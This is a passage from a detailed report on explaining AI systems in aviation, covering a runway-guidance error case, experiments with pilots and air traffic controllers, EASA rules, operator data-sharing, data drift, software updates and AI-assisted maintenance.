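The model is a good checklist for finding what a display lacks, but it does not distinguish between information that could expose an error and information that repeats the error. It also does not cover how much a pilot can absorb at once.

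### The case for and against telling the pilot more

Each additional item gives the pilot another chance to notice that something is wrong, and a pilot who understands an error is more likely to override the system for the right reason. But reading takes time. If the pilot looks down at the display for three seconds at 200 feet, the aircraft descends nearly 20 feet and travels more than 100 metres while nobody is looking at the runway. EASA describes a trade-off between detail and the mental effort of processing it, and leaves the balance to the designer.

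An explanation can also persuade a pilot to trust wrong guidance, even when there is plenty of time to read it. Suppose the display added the sentence "clear edges found on both sides of the runway". At the runway with the strip, the clear edge that the network found on the left is the edge of the strip. The display would show the same sentence on a correct approach, so the sentence should not change the pilot's confidence, and a pilot who finds it reassuring will rely more on wrong guidance.

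Probability theory makes the difference precise:

odds that the guidance is wrong, given what the pilot sees = odds beforehand × (how often the pilot sees this when the guidance is wrong ÷ how often when it is right)

For the reassuring sentence, the ratio in brackets is about 1. Suppose that guidance is wrong on one approach in 1,000, and that pilots see a marked corner off the runway on 80% of the approaches with wrong guidance and, through misjudgement, on 1% of the others. The ratio is then 80, and a pilot who sees a misplaced corner should put the probability of wrong guidance at about 7%. This is still low, but it is enough to act on, because the pilot only has to ignore the display and fly by eye. The numbers are invented, but designers can test any proposed explanation by measuring how often it appears with right and with wrong outputs and calculating this ratio. Experiments are needed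 to find out how strongly pilots respond to it.

The marked picture meets this test better than a verbal reason or a confidence figure because the pilot can compare it with something outside the system. For the same reason, the designer of the landing guidance system should display the calculated runway width rather than a sentence about clear edges.

### The pilots' position on override and liability

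In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) ask that an AI system only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome. The pilot should be able to see how the system selected the options and its confidence in each. The pilot then chooses one or none and initiates any action. The pilot must also be able to override any automation that receives input from an AI system.

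The main argument is that as long as pilots are accountable for decisions made with AI, they need a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. ECA and IFALPA also fear that shared decisions would blur liability and tempt people to protect themselves instead of choosing the best outcome. For example, a pilot receives a signal to abort a landing and can see that it is false. Landing is the better choice, but if anything goes wrong afterwards, the recording will show that the pilot ignored a warning. The pilot may therefore go around, which uses fuel and has its own risks. To avoid such situations, the organisations want the authority and liability of AI systems to stay in line with those of normal aircraft systems.

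They also reject attempts to promote trust for its own sake. They think trust should come from transparency, certification and training, and be no greater than a system's abilities justify. EASA has moved closer to this view, which amounts to calibrated reliance. In its 2026 conference paper, it warns of both over-trust and under-trust.

Designers can reply that options take time to compare. Conventional collision avoidance equipment on airliners tells the crew to climb or descend, and ground proximity warnings tell them to pull up. Each gives one clear instruction because that is safer than several options when a crew has seconds to act. A strict ban on fixed outcomes would therefore hold AI to a different standard from equipment that pilots already accept, although the position paper calls for the same standard. The pilots' best answer is that engineers can trace the logic of a conventional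 warning, which makes it easier to know when to obey it.

Pilots sometimes override a system when they should not. A pilot who has become disoriented in cloud, for example, may reject correct guidance. This is a reason to improve training and make displays clearer, but not to remove the override, because without it the crew cannot intervene when the model is wrong.

Regulators can reply that EASA already keeps a person in charge at AI Levels 1 and 2, but ECA told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers. It also warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority at its present maturity. A Level 2 system carries out decisions by itself, as Boeing's taxi system does when it steers along a route. Whether this breaks the pilots' conditions depends on what counts as initiating an action. The two positions are compatible if switching the taxi system on is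 enough, as it is with an autopilot, but Level 2 is ruled out if the pilot has to start every turn.

The pilots' organisations link accountability to control, and their interest in keeping pilots in the cockpit does not weaken that link. Their demand for an override is practical because designers know how to provide one. Their demand to see how the system selected its options is much harder to meet with current explanation methods. A stated confidence level can mislead too, as it does at the runway with the paved strip.

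### Level 3: a remote supervisor or nobody

According to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, EASA originally divided Level 3 into 3A, where people can override the system, and 3B, where they cannot. EASA's 2024 guidance concludes that a supervisor at 3A needs enough information to override a decision, and that 3B needs no end-user explanations because it has no end users.

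Applied to a future landing system, the pilot's needs would change as follows:

| Pilot's need today | Level 3A, with a remote supervisor | Level 3B, with no end user |
|---|---|---|
| Current guidance | Needed mainly for the aircraft that raises an alert | Disappears |
| Signs that the guidance is wrong | Pass to the supervisor | Pass to an independent automatic check |
| Known errors and limits | Pass to the supervisor and the operator | Pass to the operator, before departure |
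| Training in how to respond | Passes to the supervisor | Passes to the operator's emergency staff |
| Explanation after the flight | Passes to the supervisor and the operator | Passes to the operator |

A remote supervisor needs more explanation with an alert than a pilot does. The pilot has been watching the approach and can look out of the window. The supervisor may have been dealing with another aircraft, and may see the runway only through the same camera whose images have just led to the network's error. The alert therefore has to show which aircraft is affected, what is wrong, how much time is left, and what the aircraft will do if nobody responds. It helps if that default action is safe, such as climbing away from the runway.

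The supervisor also needs to know which alert to handle first. Suppose one person supervises ten aircraft, each of which needs three minutes of attention once every five hours on average. If the alerts are independent, the chance that at least one of the other nine aircraft raises an alert during those three minutes is about 9%. But alerts are often not independent. Fog at the destination could trigger the monitors of several aircraft at once, so the operator has to plan for simultaneous alerts as well as the average workload.

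If an aircraft has no pilot, the operator takes over decisions that a pilot could make on the approach. For example, if the destination has a paved strip that could be mistaken for the runway, nobody on board can switch to landing by eye, so the operator has to exclude the airport before departure or provide another source of guidance. Air traffic controllers would also need a new way to learn what the aircraft will do next, because they couldn't ask a pilot.

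Proposed Issue 3 of EASA's Concept Paper describes two forms of human oversight for Level 3, according to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system imitates a watchful human. Remote oversight would fail at the runway with the paved strip, because the monitor would raise no alert and the supervisor would have no reason to look. Delegated oversight could succeed only if the independent system used different evidence, such as surveyed runway coordinates and a position that does not come from the camera.

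Explanations would then matter mostly to the people who design and approve both systems. Guillaume Soudain of EASA told Aviation Week that full oversight of the design phase is mandatory at every level. Responsibility is less settled. EASA advises authorities to ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision in advanced automation, but does not answer that question in its conference paper.

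## Experiments on whether explanations help pilots and controllers

In theory, the marked picture on the landing guidance display helps a pilot notice a misplaced runway corner. To test this, researchers would have to show pilots right and wrong guidance, with and without the picture, and count how often they follow each. None of the studies described here did this. Researchers have interviewed pilots, tested an assistant for emergency decisions, and shown air traffic controllers several kinds of explanation. They learned a good deal about what professionals want, but much less about whether explanations help them catch errors.

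### Why acceptance is not enough

These studies and others like them measure six main outcomes:

| Outcome | Usual measure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Ratings of statements such as "I can understand why the system suggested that solution" | People can be sure of a wrong idea of how the system works |
| Stated trust | Ratings of confidence in the system | People may say they trust a tool and still check it, or the reverse |
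| Acceptance | How often people follow the advice, or whether they would like to use the tool | Following wrong advice also counts as acceptance |
| Workload | Ratings of effort, or recordings of brain activity | Workload can fall because people check less |
| Decision quality | Comparison with a decision that experts consider good, and the time taken | People might have decided the same without the system |
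| Calibrated reliance | How often people follow right advice, compared with how often they follow wrong advice | The system has to be wrong during the test |

An invented example shows how acceptance can rise while calibrated reliance falls. Pilots receive 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. One group sees only the recommendations, and another also sees explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
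|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 6 of 20 (30%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All recommendations accepted | 70% | 84% |
| Gap between the first two rates | 50 points | 5 points |
| Correct responses | 78% | 72% |

The pilots who saw the explanations accepted wrong recommendations almost as readily as right ones, so a researcher who measured only acceptance would mistakenly call the explanations a success.

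The problem is visible in the share of correct responses here, but it would not be if wrong recommendations were rare. If only one recommendation in 100 were wrong and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the explanations would raise the share of correct responses from about 80% to 84%. Pilots would accept many more right recommendations, which would hide the few extra wrong ones they accepted, however dangerous those were. Researchers therefore have to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations separately.

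### What pilots ask for

For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (2021), Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed three test pilots and one former airline pilot, all experienced, for about an hour and a half each. The researchers did not show them a system, but asked about teamwork, existing automation and their attitudes to AI.

The pilots wanted explanations mainly when a system's suggestion differed from what they expected. They worried less about trust than about software that fails to keep up when the plan changes and so adds work at the busiest moment. One pilot, describing how he monitors instruments today, said he only checks that the hydraulic pressure is in the green range and does not interpret a reading of 260 or 280 bar.

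An explanation that appears only after the pilot is surprised would not help at the runway with the paved strip, because the guidance there looks normal and the pilot has no reason to ask for one. The interviews with test pilots are also a narrow basis for design. Zhang and colleagues are confident that more interviews would have given similar results, but test pilots often work with unfinished equipment and may worry more about equipment failures than airline pilots do.

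Pilots may also overestimate how well they notice problems. The four interviewees reported no difficulty in monitoring automation, but the researchers treat this answer with caution because many studies have found such difficulties. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) describes focus groups on a trained model that warns Airbus A320 crews when an approach is likely to become unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. The pilots said they usually recognise such approaches and know what to do, which may be true, but they cannot easily report the cases they failed to notice.

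### A recommendation that leaves something out

Zhang later led an experiment on diversions, in which a flight has to land somewhere other than its planned destination. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, all but two of them first officers. Each pilot sat alone in an A320 simulator with a tablet that compared nearby airports. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

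- **Baseline:** a table of airports with their runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel, available only in an emergency.
- **Recommendations:** the same table in an emergency, with up to three recommended airports. Yellow or red marks showed which criteria an airport barely met or failed.
- **Continuous support:** the table with coloured marks during normal flight and in an emergency, but no recommendations.
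- **Combined:** continuous support during normal flight, and recommendations in an emergency.

The marks were a simple form of explanation, since they showed how the software had assessed each airport.

In the last of three scenarios, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, which looked sensible, but other flights to Hamburg would also divert there, and the software did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

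| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover and gave traffic as a reason | Avoided Hanover for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | None |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | None |

This is the strongest evidence in these studies that AI advice can lead professional pilots to overlook something important, but it is statistically weak. If recommendations made no difference, a gap at least as large as one pilot versus six would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues compared three versions with the baseline, and a simple correction for making three comparisons raises the figure to 6%. The results for the other two versions could easily be due to chance.

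The red marks may have caused part of the problem by making a minor drawback look serious. Berlin was a good alternative, but its runway was slightly wet, which the software accurately marked in red. Seven of the eight baseline pilots chose Berlin and treated the wet runway as unimportant. Many pilots who saw the mark also considered the runway safe but found the colour hard to ignore. One explained: "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good."

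The experiment cannot separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the recommendations, because no group received recommendations without marks. Continuous support comes closest to testing explanations alone, but it also gave pilots information earlier.

In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the software recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected resistance because four pilots they had consulted preferred to stay in Europe. But 31 of the 32 participants chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with the baseline version, which gave neither recommendations nor coloured marks. Without the baseline group, participants would have appeared to choose Casablanca because the software recommended it.

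The software saved time in some cases. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those with the baseline. Pilots with recommendations alone were no faster than those with continuous support, apparently because they had to check the recommendations. In the heart attack scenario, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Many pilots with the combined version had already planned for Casablanca during normal flight and used the recommendation to confirm their plan.

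When the pilots asked for more transparency, they mostly wanted to know what the figures covered. Seventeen asked about this, for example whether the remaining fuel included the final reserve, while only three asked why the software recommended a particular airport. Questions about what the figures cover are also more useful for finding an error like the one at Hanover. Asking whether the software accounts for traffic would reveal that it doesn't, while an explanation of how it weighs flying time against weather would not reveal this.

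The software used a formula that the researchers had adjusted by hand, not a trained model. Its error arose because the formula left out a factor, and pilots could learn about that omission in advance. A neural network that mistakes a paved strip for a runway has the relevant information but classifies it wrongly, so a list of its inputs would not reveal the error. The pilots also worked alone, whereas in an airliner a second pilot might have mentioned the traffic.

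### More explanation, less agreement

Two European research projects tested explanations with air traffic controllers. Both concerned conflicts, in which aircraft will come too close to each other unless at least one changes course or height. In these controllers' airspace, aircraft must normally stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

The MAHALO project varied both the advice and the amount of explanation. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 experienced controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. The controllers supervised a program that managed simulated traffic and suggested a new heading when it found a conflict. Some suggestions imitated the individual controller's usual solutions, some imitated the group's, and others came from a search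 for the best solution by objective measures, regardless of the controllers' preferences.

Controllers saw each type of suggestion at three levels of detail. The simplest display showed only a line for the new heading. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The most detailed also explained the solution in words, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

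The level of detail had no significant overall effect, though responses were slightly less favourable to more detailed displays. Westin and colleagues suggest that the details helped controllers compare the advised distance between the aircraft with the distance they preferred. In one Italian scenario with the most detailed display, controllers whose usual distance was close to the advised distance typically left the advised distance unchanged, while the others changed it by a median of 2.6 nautical miles.

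If this interpretation is right, the explanation helped controllers see that a suggestion did not suit them and change it, even though acceptance did not rise. But a suggestion that differs from a controller's preference is not necessarily wrong, so the experiment did not measure calibrated reliance. The controllers also saw the same two traffic situations nine times each, and those in Italy could modify advice but not reject it.

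The ARTIMATION project compared three ways of presenting a solution in a test with 21 people in Toulouse (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, 2024). Eleven were experts, mostly instructors, and ten were students near the end of their training. The solutions came from a genetic algorithm, not a trained model. The algorithm generates many possible sets of routes and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones.

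Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then saw the program's solution for 30 to 60 seconds. They drew the solution they would use and answered questions. The plain display showed the suggested routes and instructions. A heat map added green areas for safe routes and red areas for conflicts. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with what to do if the controller waited too long.

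The explanations did not improve the participants' ratings of their own understanding. The table gives the reported averages on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Conflicts | Plain display | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand | Easy | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| | Hard | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the program generated it | Easy | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
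| | Hard | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The extra graphics made the solution harder to read without making its reasons clearer. Participants rated their desire to use the tool in future at 3.22 on average with the plain display and 2.23 with the heat map. Their confidence when using the tool was slightly higher with the heat map (3.22 against 2.89), but trust did not differ significantly between the displays. A researcher could therefore rank the displays differently depending on which question they asked.

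All eleven experts preferred the plain display, mainly because it let them decide faster. Students trusted the solutions more than experts did, and several began to doubt their own solution when the program's differed. This openness is useful when the program is right, but it could make beginners more likely to follow wrong advice. Hurter and colleagues did not test this, because they included no deliberately wrong solutions.

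A later paper is more favourable to the heat map. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) report that it reduced workload, measured with scalp electrodes, and made both experts and students more willing to use the system. The participants appear to be the same 21 people, since their numbers, ages and sexes match, so the paper is not independent confirmation. Its result on willingness also conflicts with the earlier ratings. Lower workload is not clearly a benefit either, because a controller who accepts a solution without checking it also works less hard.

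### Watching an agent make mistakes

Controllers in Project Bluebird, a British partnership that includes the air traffic service NATS, could observe real weaknesses in AI agents. For *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while watching two agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and chooses only the next instruction, while Falcon uses optimisation to plan the routes of several aircraft together.

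For a selected aircraft, the display circled the other aircraft that limited the agent's options for it. It also listed the agent's recent instructions and, for Falcon, showed the planned routes as lines. The controllers used this information to diagnose errors. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as a risk because it was catching up with another. The controllers could see that it was only 12 knots faster, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. In another case, they could not work out why Hawk was still steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own route.

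Falcon's plans gave the controllers more information, but the controllers found its behaviour harder to interpret. Their trust depended mainly on whether an agent controlled traffic as well as a competent colleague would. One controller described "a sort of increasing amount of negativity" after an agent repeatedly failed to act early.

In these examples, people used explanations to find faults, which is what calibrated reliance requires. But the observations are preliminary and lack a comparison group, and Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part. The controllers only watched, so they could concentrate on criticising the agent, and they might have found fewer faults while managing traffic themselves. The faults they described were mostly overcautious or clumsy behaviour rather than dangerous behaviour.

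Some research on explanations for controllers involves no controllers. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* suggests that its bar charts of a program's inputs will build trust, but nobody tested whether controllers can read the charts or use them to tell a good program from a faulty one.

### From controllers to pilots

The controllers in ARTIMATION could study a solution for up to a minute, about twice as long as a small aeroplane approaching at 70 knots takes to descend from 200 feet to the ground. If experts found the more detailed displays too slow, pilots close to landing would have even more reason to find them too slow. The pilots in the diversion experiment also took much longer to decide than pilots do on an approach. After the engine failure, the software saved them more time than the small aeroplane takes to descend from 500 feet to the ground.

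Controllers and pilots also look at different things. A controller manages many aircraft on one screen, and some participants in ARTIMATION complained that the heat map covered important radar information. In the cockpit, the bigger problem is time spent looking away from the runway. But a pilot can check the marked picture against the view outside, while the controllers could judge the program only by the traffic on a screen. The poor results for heat maps are therefore a reason to keep the cockpit display simple, but not strong evidence against the marked picture.

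MAHALO's finding about preferences also applies less to landing. Controllers can reasonably prefer different distances between the same aircraft, but the runway's location is not a matter of preference. The finding is more relevant to diversions, where pilots may disagree about how to weigh a wet runway against a longer flight.

The studies suggest that detailed explanations are better suited to training than to live operations. Participants in ARTIMATION thought the heat map and storyboard more useful for training than for live traffic. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a tool that lets controllers and instructors replay an agent's decisions step by step after an exercise. Its designers think that so much detail would be an unnecessary burden in routine operations. Pilots could use similar replays of approaches with paved strips to learn what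 misplaced corners look like, but no experiment has yet shown that this improves their performance in flight.

### What the studies cannot show about rare failures

Only the diversion experiment deliberately included a poor recommendation and measured how people responded:

| Study | Participants | Was the system wrong during the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, interviews | 4 experienced pilots | There was no system |
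| Zhang and colleagues, diversions | 32 professional airline pilots | Yes, by design, in the Hanover scenario |
| Westin and colleagues | 34 experienced controllers | Not by design, but some advice did not match their preferences |
| Hurter and colleagues | 11 current instructors and former controllers, 10 students without licences | Not by design |
| Procter and colleagues | Controllers, number not given | Yes, in the controllers' judgement |

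Researchers cannot just wait for errors to occur. The diversion experiment included 96 decisions. If landing guidance were wrong on one approach in 1,000, a test with 96 approaches would have about a 90% chance of containing no wrong guidance.

Planting errors solves this problem, but a pilot who has just seen the system fail will probably watch it more closely than one who has used it for years without trouble. The SafeTeam Consortium warns that controllers may come to rely too much on advisory tools after repeated use. An experiment that lasts a few hours cannot show how strong this effect becomes over months.

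A better experiment would have each pilot fly perhaps 20 approaches with correct guidance, then one with wrong guidance that puts the corners on a paved strip. Half of the pilots would see the marked picture. The experiment could test each pilot on wrong guidance only once, because after the first error the pilot would expect another. If 50% of pilots without the picture and 30% of those with it followed the wrong guidance too far, researchers would need about 90 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

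The diversion experiment had eight pilots per group. Zhang and colleagues paid each pilot €150, so fees for 180 pilots would be €27,000. An aircraft equipment programme could easily afford that, and recruiting so many pilots would probably be harder than paying them. Even then, the experiment would cover only the error the researchers chose. A picture that helps pilots notice a paved strip might not help them notice a runway marked a few metres too far to one side.

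## What airlines and maintenance organisations need to know

Suppose landing guidance is wrong on one approach in 1,000. A pilot who flies 200 approaches a year will get wrong guidance about once in five years, but an operator whose crews fly 10,000 approaches a year will have about ten cases a year. Operators can therefore find errors that are too rare to show up in an experiment or in one pilot's experience, if someone recognises and records them.

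The operator also makes most of its decisions before the pilot gets into the aircraft. It decides at which airports and in what weather crews may use the guidance, what they practise, and what they do when the guidance disappears. It must then notice if the system gets worse, and it answers to the authority for the safety of its flights. The operator needs to know on which runways and in which months low sun affects the guidance, while a pilot needs to know whether it will affect this evening's approach.

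### What manufacturers and operators have to tell each other

| Information from the manufacturer | Decision for the operator | Example for the landing guidance system |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Where and when crews may use the system | Hard runways, daylight, weather good enough to fly by eye |
| Known weak conditions | What to forbid, and what to practise | Low sun, haze |
| Performance by airport or weather | Whether the general figures apply to its own routes | Error rate at each of its airports, with the number of approaches behind it |
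| Effects of updates | Whether to install a new version, and what to change first | Results of the old and new versions on the same images, for each condition |

The number of approaches matters because a small sample may contain no errors by chance. If the guidance made no errors in ten approaches to an airport, its true error rate there could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

In return, the operator should report any wrong guidance, along with the recordings, the weather, the aircraft and the software version. It should also report changes at its airports, such as new paving, and how many approaches went well. Without that number, the manufacturer cannot tell whether six errors came from 100 approaches or from 10,000. European rules already require operators to report malfunctions and defects to the authority and the designer, but they do not require them to report every uneventful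 approach.

Contracts can interrupt this exchange. The operator, like the authority, may have to go through the manufacturer and the display supplier to reach the specialist company that trained the network. If the operator's contract covers software updates but not an explanation of what they change, the operator may receive a new version described only as "improved performance". Reports of wrong guidance have to go back through the same companies, any of which may fail to pass them on.

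Trade secrets are easier to deal with. The specialist may refuse to reveal which airports its training images come from, but the operator can send a list of its own airports and ask for the error rate on similar runways. Similarly, EASA says audits must allow people to assess the algorithms, data and design processes, but companies do not always have to publish their intellectual property.

Ownership of fleet data causes more trouble. The manufacturer needs images from the operator's aircraft to find new kinds of error, but the operator may want payment for them, or fear that they will help a competitor or be used in court. Crews may fear discipline for what the recordings show. A single operator also often has too little data to reveal a pattern. EASA's Data4Safety programme already combines safety reports, flight data and air traffic data from across Europe. A similar pool could hold error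 counts for AI systems without showing manufacturers or competitors which airline supplied them.

### Safety management and continuous assessment

Airlines control their own risks through a safety management system, a set of routines with four parts: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. For the landing guidance system, the policy would name the person who can withdraw it from use. In risk management, the airline might find that aircraft approaching a west-facing runway on spring and autumn evenings fly into low sun, and forbid use of the guidance there on those evenings. Assurance means checking the recordings to see whether crews follow the rule and whether it has reduced errors. Promotion covers training and telling crews why the rule exists.

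European rules do not require private owners of simple aircraft to have such a system. Daedalean designed the landing guidance for small private aircraft, so the manufacturer would have to do much of the monitoring for these customers. EASA has no AI-specific method for the risk assessment that airlines make before they introduce a system, but it plans to develop one with its AI rules.

In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks for continuous safety assessment after a system enters service. Under objective SA-02, the applicant should identify the data to record, and under SA-03 it should define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to show whether the design assumptions still hold. Under ORG-03, EASA also asks organisations to use operational data and in-service events to find and resolve problems. It suggests updating the original safety assessment with these data to see whether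 the safety margin has shrunk. If the manufacturer finds a potentially unsafe condition, it must investigate and report it, and the authority can issue an airworthiness directive, which operators must follow.

For the landing guidance system, the metric could be the share of approaches on which the guidance is more than 5 metres off to one side at 200 feet. The manufacturer might set a target of 0.5%, an alert threshold of 0.6% and an evaluation period of three months. These invented figures seem to satisfy SA-03, but SA-03 does not specify whether the manufacturer must calculate the share for each airport or only for the whole fleet. SA-02 and SA-03 apply to the applicant, normally the manufacturer, although the data come from its customers' aircraft.

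### Data drift

The approved model stays fixed, but the conditions in which it works can change. Data drift is a change over time in the data that a model receives, compared with the data its developers used. It can raise the average error rate even if the model performs as well as before in each condition:

fleet error rate = the sum, over all conditions, of (share of approaches in that condition × error rate in that condition)

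In an invented example, the guidance is wrong on 4% of approaches in haze and 0.2% of the others. If 5% of approaches are in haze, the fleet error rate is 0.39%. If the operator opens routes to hazier airports and that share rises to 20%, the fleet error rate rises to 0.96%. The operator could then restrict the guidance in haze. But if an airport repaints its runway or a camera lens gets scratched, the error rate within a condition can rise, and the operator has to find out where.

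The system's own monitor may not detect unfamiliar data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that most detectors of such data were designed for models that classify whole images. Few exist for models that locate objects, such as a runway. A low number of alerts is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

Some unfamiliar data also lie within the approved limits. EASA calls data "novelty" if they fit the operational design domain as written but would fall outside it if the developers had described it with one more parameter. A runway with a paved strip beside it could be an example if the altitude, distance and brightness are all within limits but the domain has no parameter for what lies next to the runway.

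### An update to the landing guidance system

Military & Aerospace Electronics notes that developers may retrain a model when they have new operational data, which can improve its performance but also raises new certification questions. EASA says design organisations may need new criteria for classifying changes to AI systems.

Suppose pilots complain that the guidance switches off too often in haze. The manufacturer adds hazy images, retrains the network and, once it has approval, releases version 2. The people at the operator then need different information:

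| Who | What they need to know | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety manager | Why the manufacturer retrained the network, the errors of both versions in each condition, and how to return to version 1 | The risk assessment, the airport list and the alert thresholds |
| Training department | Which exercises no longer match the system | A new exercise in which the guidance stays on in haze but is wrong |
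| Pilots | That the guidance now stays on in thicker haze, and where they may not use it | The pre-flight notice and the approach procedure |
| Maintenance staff | The new software's part number and how to check the installation | The installation task and the aircraft's records |

The new exercise matters because pilots may have learned to treat a shutdown as a sign that visibility is getting poor. Version 2 removes that cue, so relying on it can become unsafe even though the system has improved.

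The operator can rarely update all its aircraft on the same day. While the old and new versions are both in use, the simplest procedure is to apply the stricter limits to every aircraft, so that pilots who change aircraft do not have to remember two sets. A gradual introduction also makes it fairer to compare the two versions, because both fly in the same season and weather.

The manufacturer then collects results from all customers. These invented figures show how many approaches had guidance more than 5 metres off to one side, in the three months before and after the update:

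| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All approaches | 200 of 40,000 (0.50%) | 120 of 40,000 (0.30%) |
| Runways with a paved strip | 4 of 400 (1%) | 24 of 400 (6%) |
| All other runways | 196 of 39,600 (0.49%) | 96 of 39,600 (0.24%) |

The fleet average has improved by 40% and is far from the alert threshold of 0.6%, but the error rate at runways with a paved strip is six times as high. One possible cause is that a new contractor mislabelled the strips in the additional images.

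To obtain these figures, the manufacturer needs a way to recognise wrong guidance that the monitor missed. Pilots report only the errors they notice. After each flight, a program could compare the guidance with the recorded satellite position and the surveyed runway centreline. Satellite positions are usually accurate to a few metres, so a 10-metre error would be detectable. Where satellite signals are jammed, the program could still check the calculated runway width.

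The manufacturer should then sort the errors by airport, aircraft and software version. An error that occurs on one aircraft at every airport suggests a camera fault, while one that occurs on many aircraft at the same airport suggests a problem with the model. Sorting by distance from the runway is also useful, because an error near the ground is more urgent and leaves the pilot less time to correct it. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a public set of images for testing runway detection, divides the approach into three segments to show how performance changes as the runway gets larger in the picture.

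Suppose the 24 errors come from four airports, with six errors in 100 approaches at each. If the true rate were still 1%, the chance of six or more errors at a given airport would be less than 0.1%. A manufacturer that watches hundreds of airports might occasionally see one such result by chance, but would be very unlikely to see four at once. Someone still has to look at pictures of the four airports to discover that they all have paved strips.

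An operator would struggle to find this alone. If its crews fly 20 approaches a month to one of these airports, there is a 29% chance that they encounter no errors in the first month. A single error would also be weak evidence, since version 1 would have produced at least one error in 18% of months.

Once the manufacturer has found the pattern, operators can forbid the guidance at runways with strips, even before the cause is known. In this example, that is better than going back to version 1. It would leave 96 errors in three months instead of 200, but 400 approaches would be flown without guidance. The manufacturer also has to tell private owners.

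### Planning and inspecting

Under European rules, one kind of organisation plans what maintenance each aircraft needs and when, and another carries it out. Airlines often have their own planning organisation. EASA gives an example of AI for each kind of organisation.

Planners now schedule corrosion inspections at fixed intervals, which they adjust from time to time for the whole fleet. EASA describes a model that would instead estimate the corrosion risk for each area of each aircraft, based on the weather, pollutants and de-icing fluids the aircraft has been exposed to, the cargo it has carried, and earlier findings across the fleet. Planners could receive regular reports, or a warning when the risk passes a threshold.

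The model could justify either an earlier inspection or a later one. When it predicts high risk, a technician opens the area and sees whether there is corrosion, but when it predicts low risk, nobody looks until the later date. Planners should therefore continue to inspect a random sample of low-risk areas at the old interval. They also need to see which data the prediction used, since an aircraft might appear to be at low risk only because nobody recorded that it carried seafood.

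In EASA's other example, an AI system would examine infrared pictures of aircraft structures, which can reveal trapped water or separated layers. The system would mark suspicious areas and classify the damage, but the inspector would decide what to do and sign for it. EASA expects the system to make inspections more consistent, especially at night, when people's attention falls, but warns that inspectors may check less thoroughly where it has marked nothing. To reduce this risk, inspectors could record their own findings before they see the system's.

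EASA compares training such a model to calibrating conventional test equipment. The maintenance organisation would train it on standard samples defined by the aircraft manufacturer, then show that it classifies all the standard samples correctly. If the training and test samples are the same, the test shows only that the model has learned those samples. Maintenance organisations should therefore apply EASA's rule on separate test data here too.

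### Evidence that a technician can check

A predicted failure is harder to act on because the part still works. Suppose software predicts that an engine bearing will fail within 20 flights. A useful work order would show that vibration has risen by a third over the last 30 flights, with no such rise in the other engine. It would also include an instruction to check the oil filter for metal particles, the next step if there are none, and the share of earlier predictions of this kind that proved right. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) makes the general point that engineers must be able to verify a recommendation before they act on it. Without such evidence, a technician who finds nothing wrong has to either ignore the prediction or sign for a replacement that may be unnecessary.

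Many researchers instead offer attribution maps, which are heat maps of the sensor readings over time. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds on neural networks that predict the remaining life of simulated jet engines. They removed the 20% of sensor readings that each map ranked highest. The predicted life changed by about 35 cycles, or roughly 35 flights, with two of the methods, but by only 13 cycles with the third, which uses the network's own attention weights. The comparison is imperfect because the attention weights came from a different type of network, and the results do not include a baseline in which readings were removed at random. The attention weights in this test could also show only when the important readings occurred, not which sensors they came from.

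Small amounts of sensor noise hardly affected the maps. But when the researchers retrained the same type of network from a different random start, the rankings agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.56 for the two better methods. After a software update, a work order might therefore point to a different sensor even though nothing in the engine has changed. Technicians need to know this, or they may look for a new fault.

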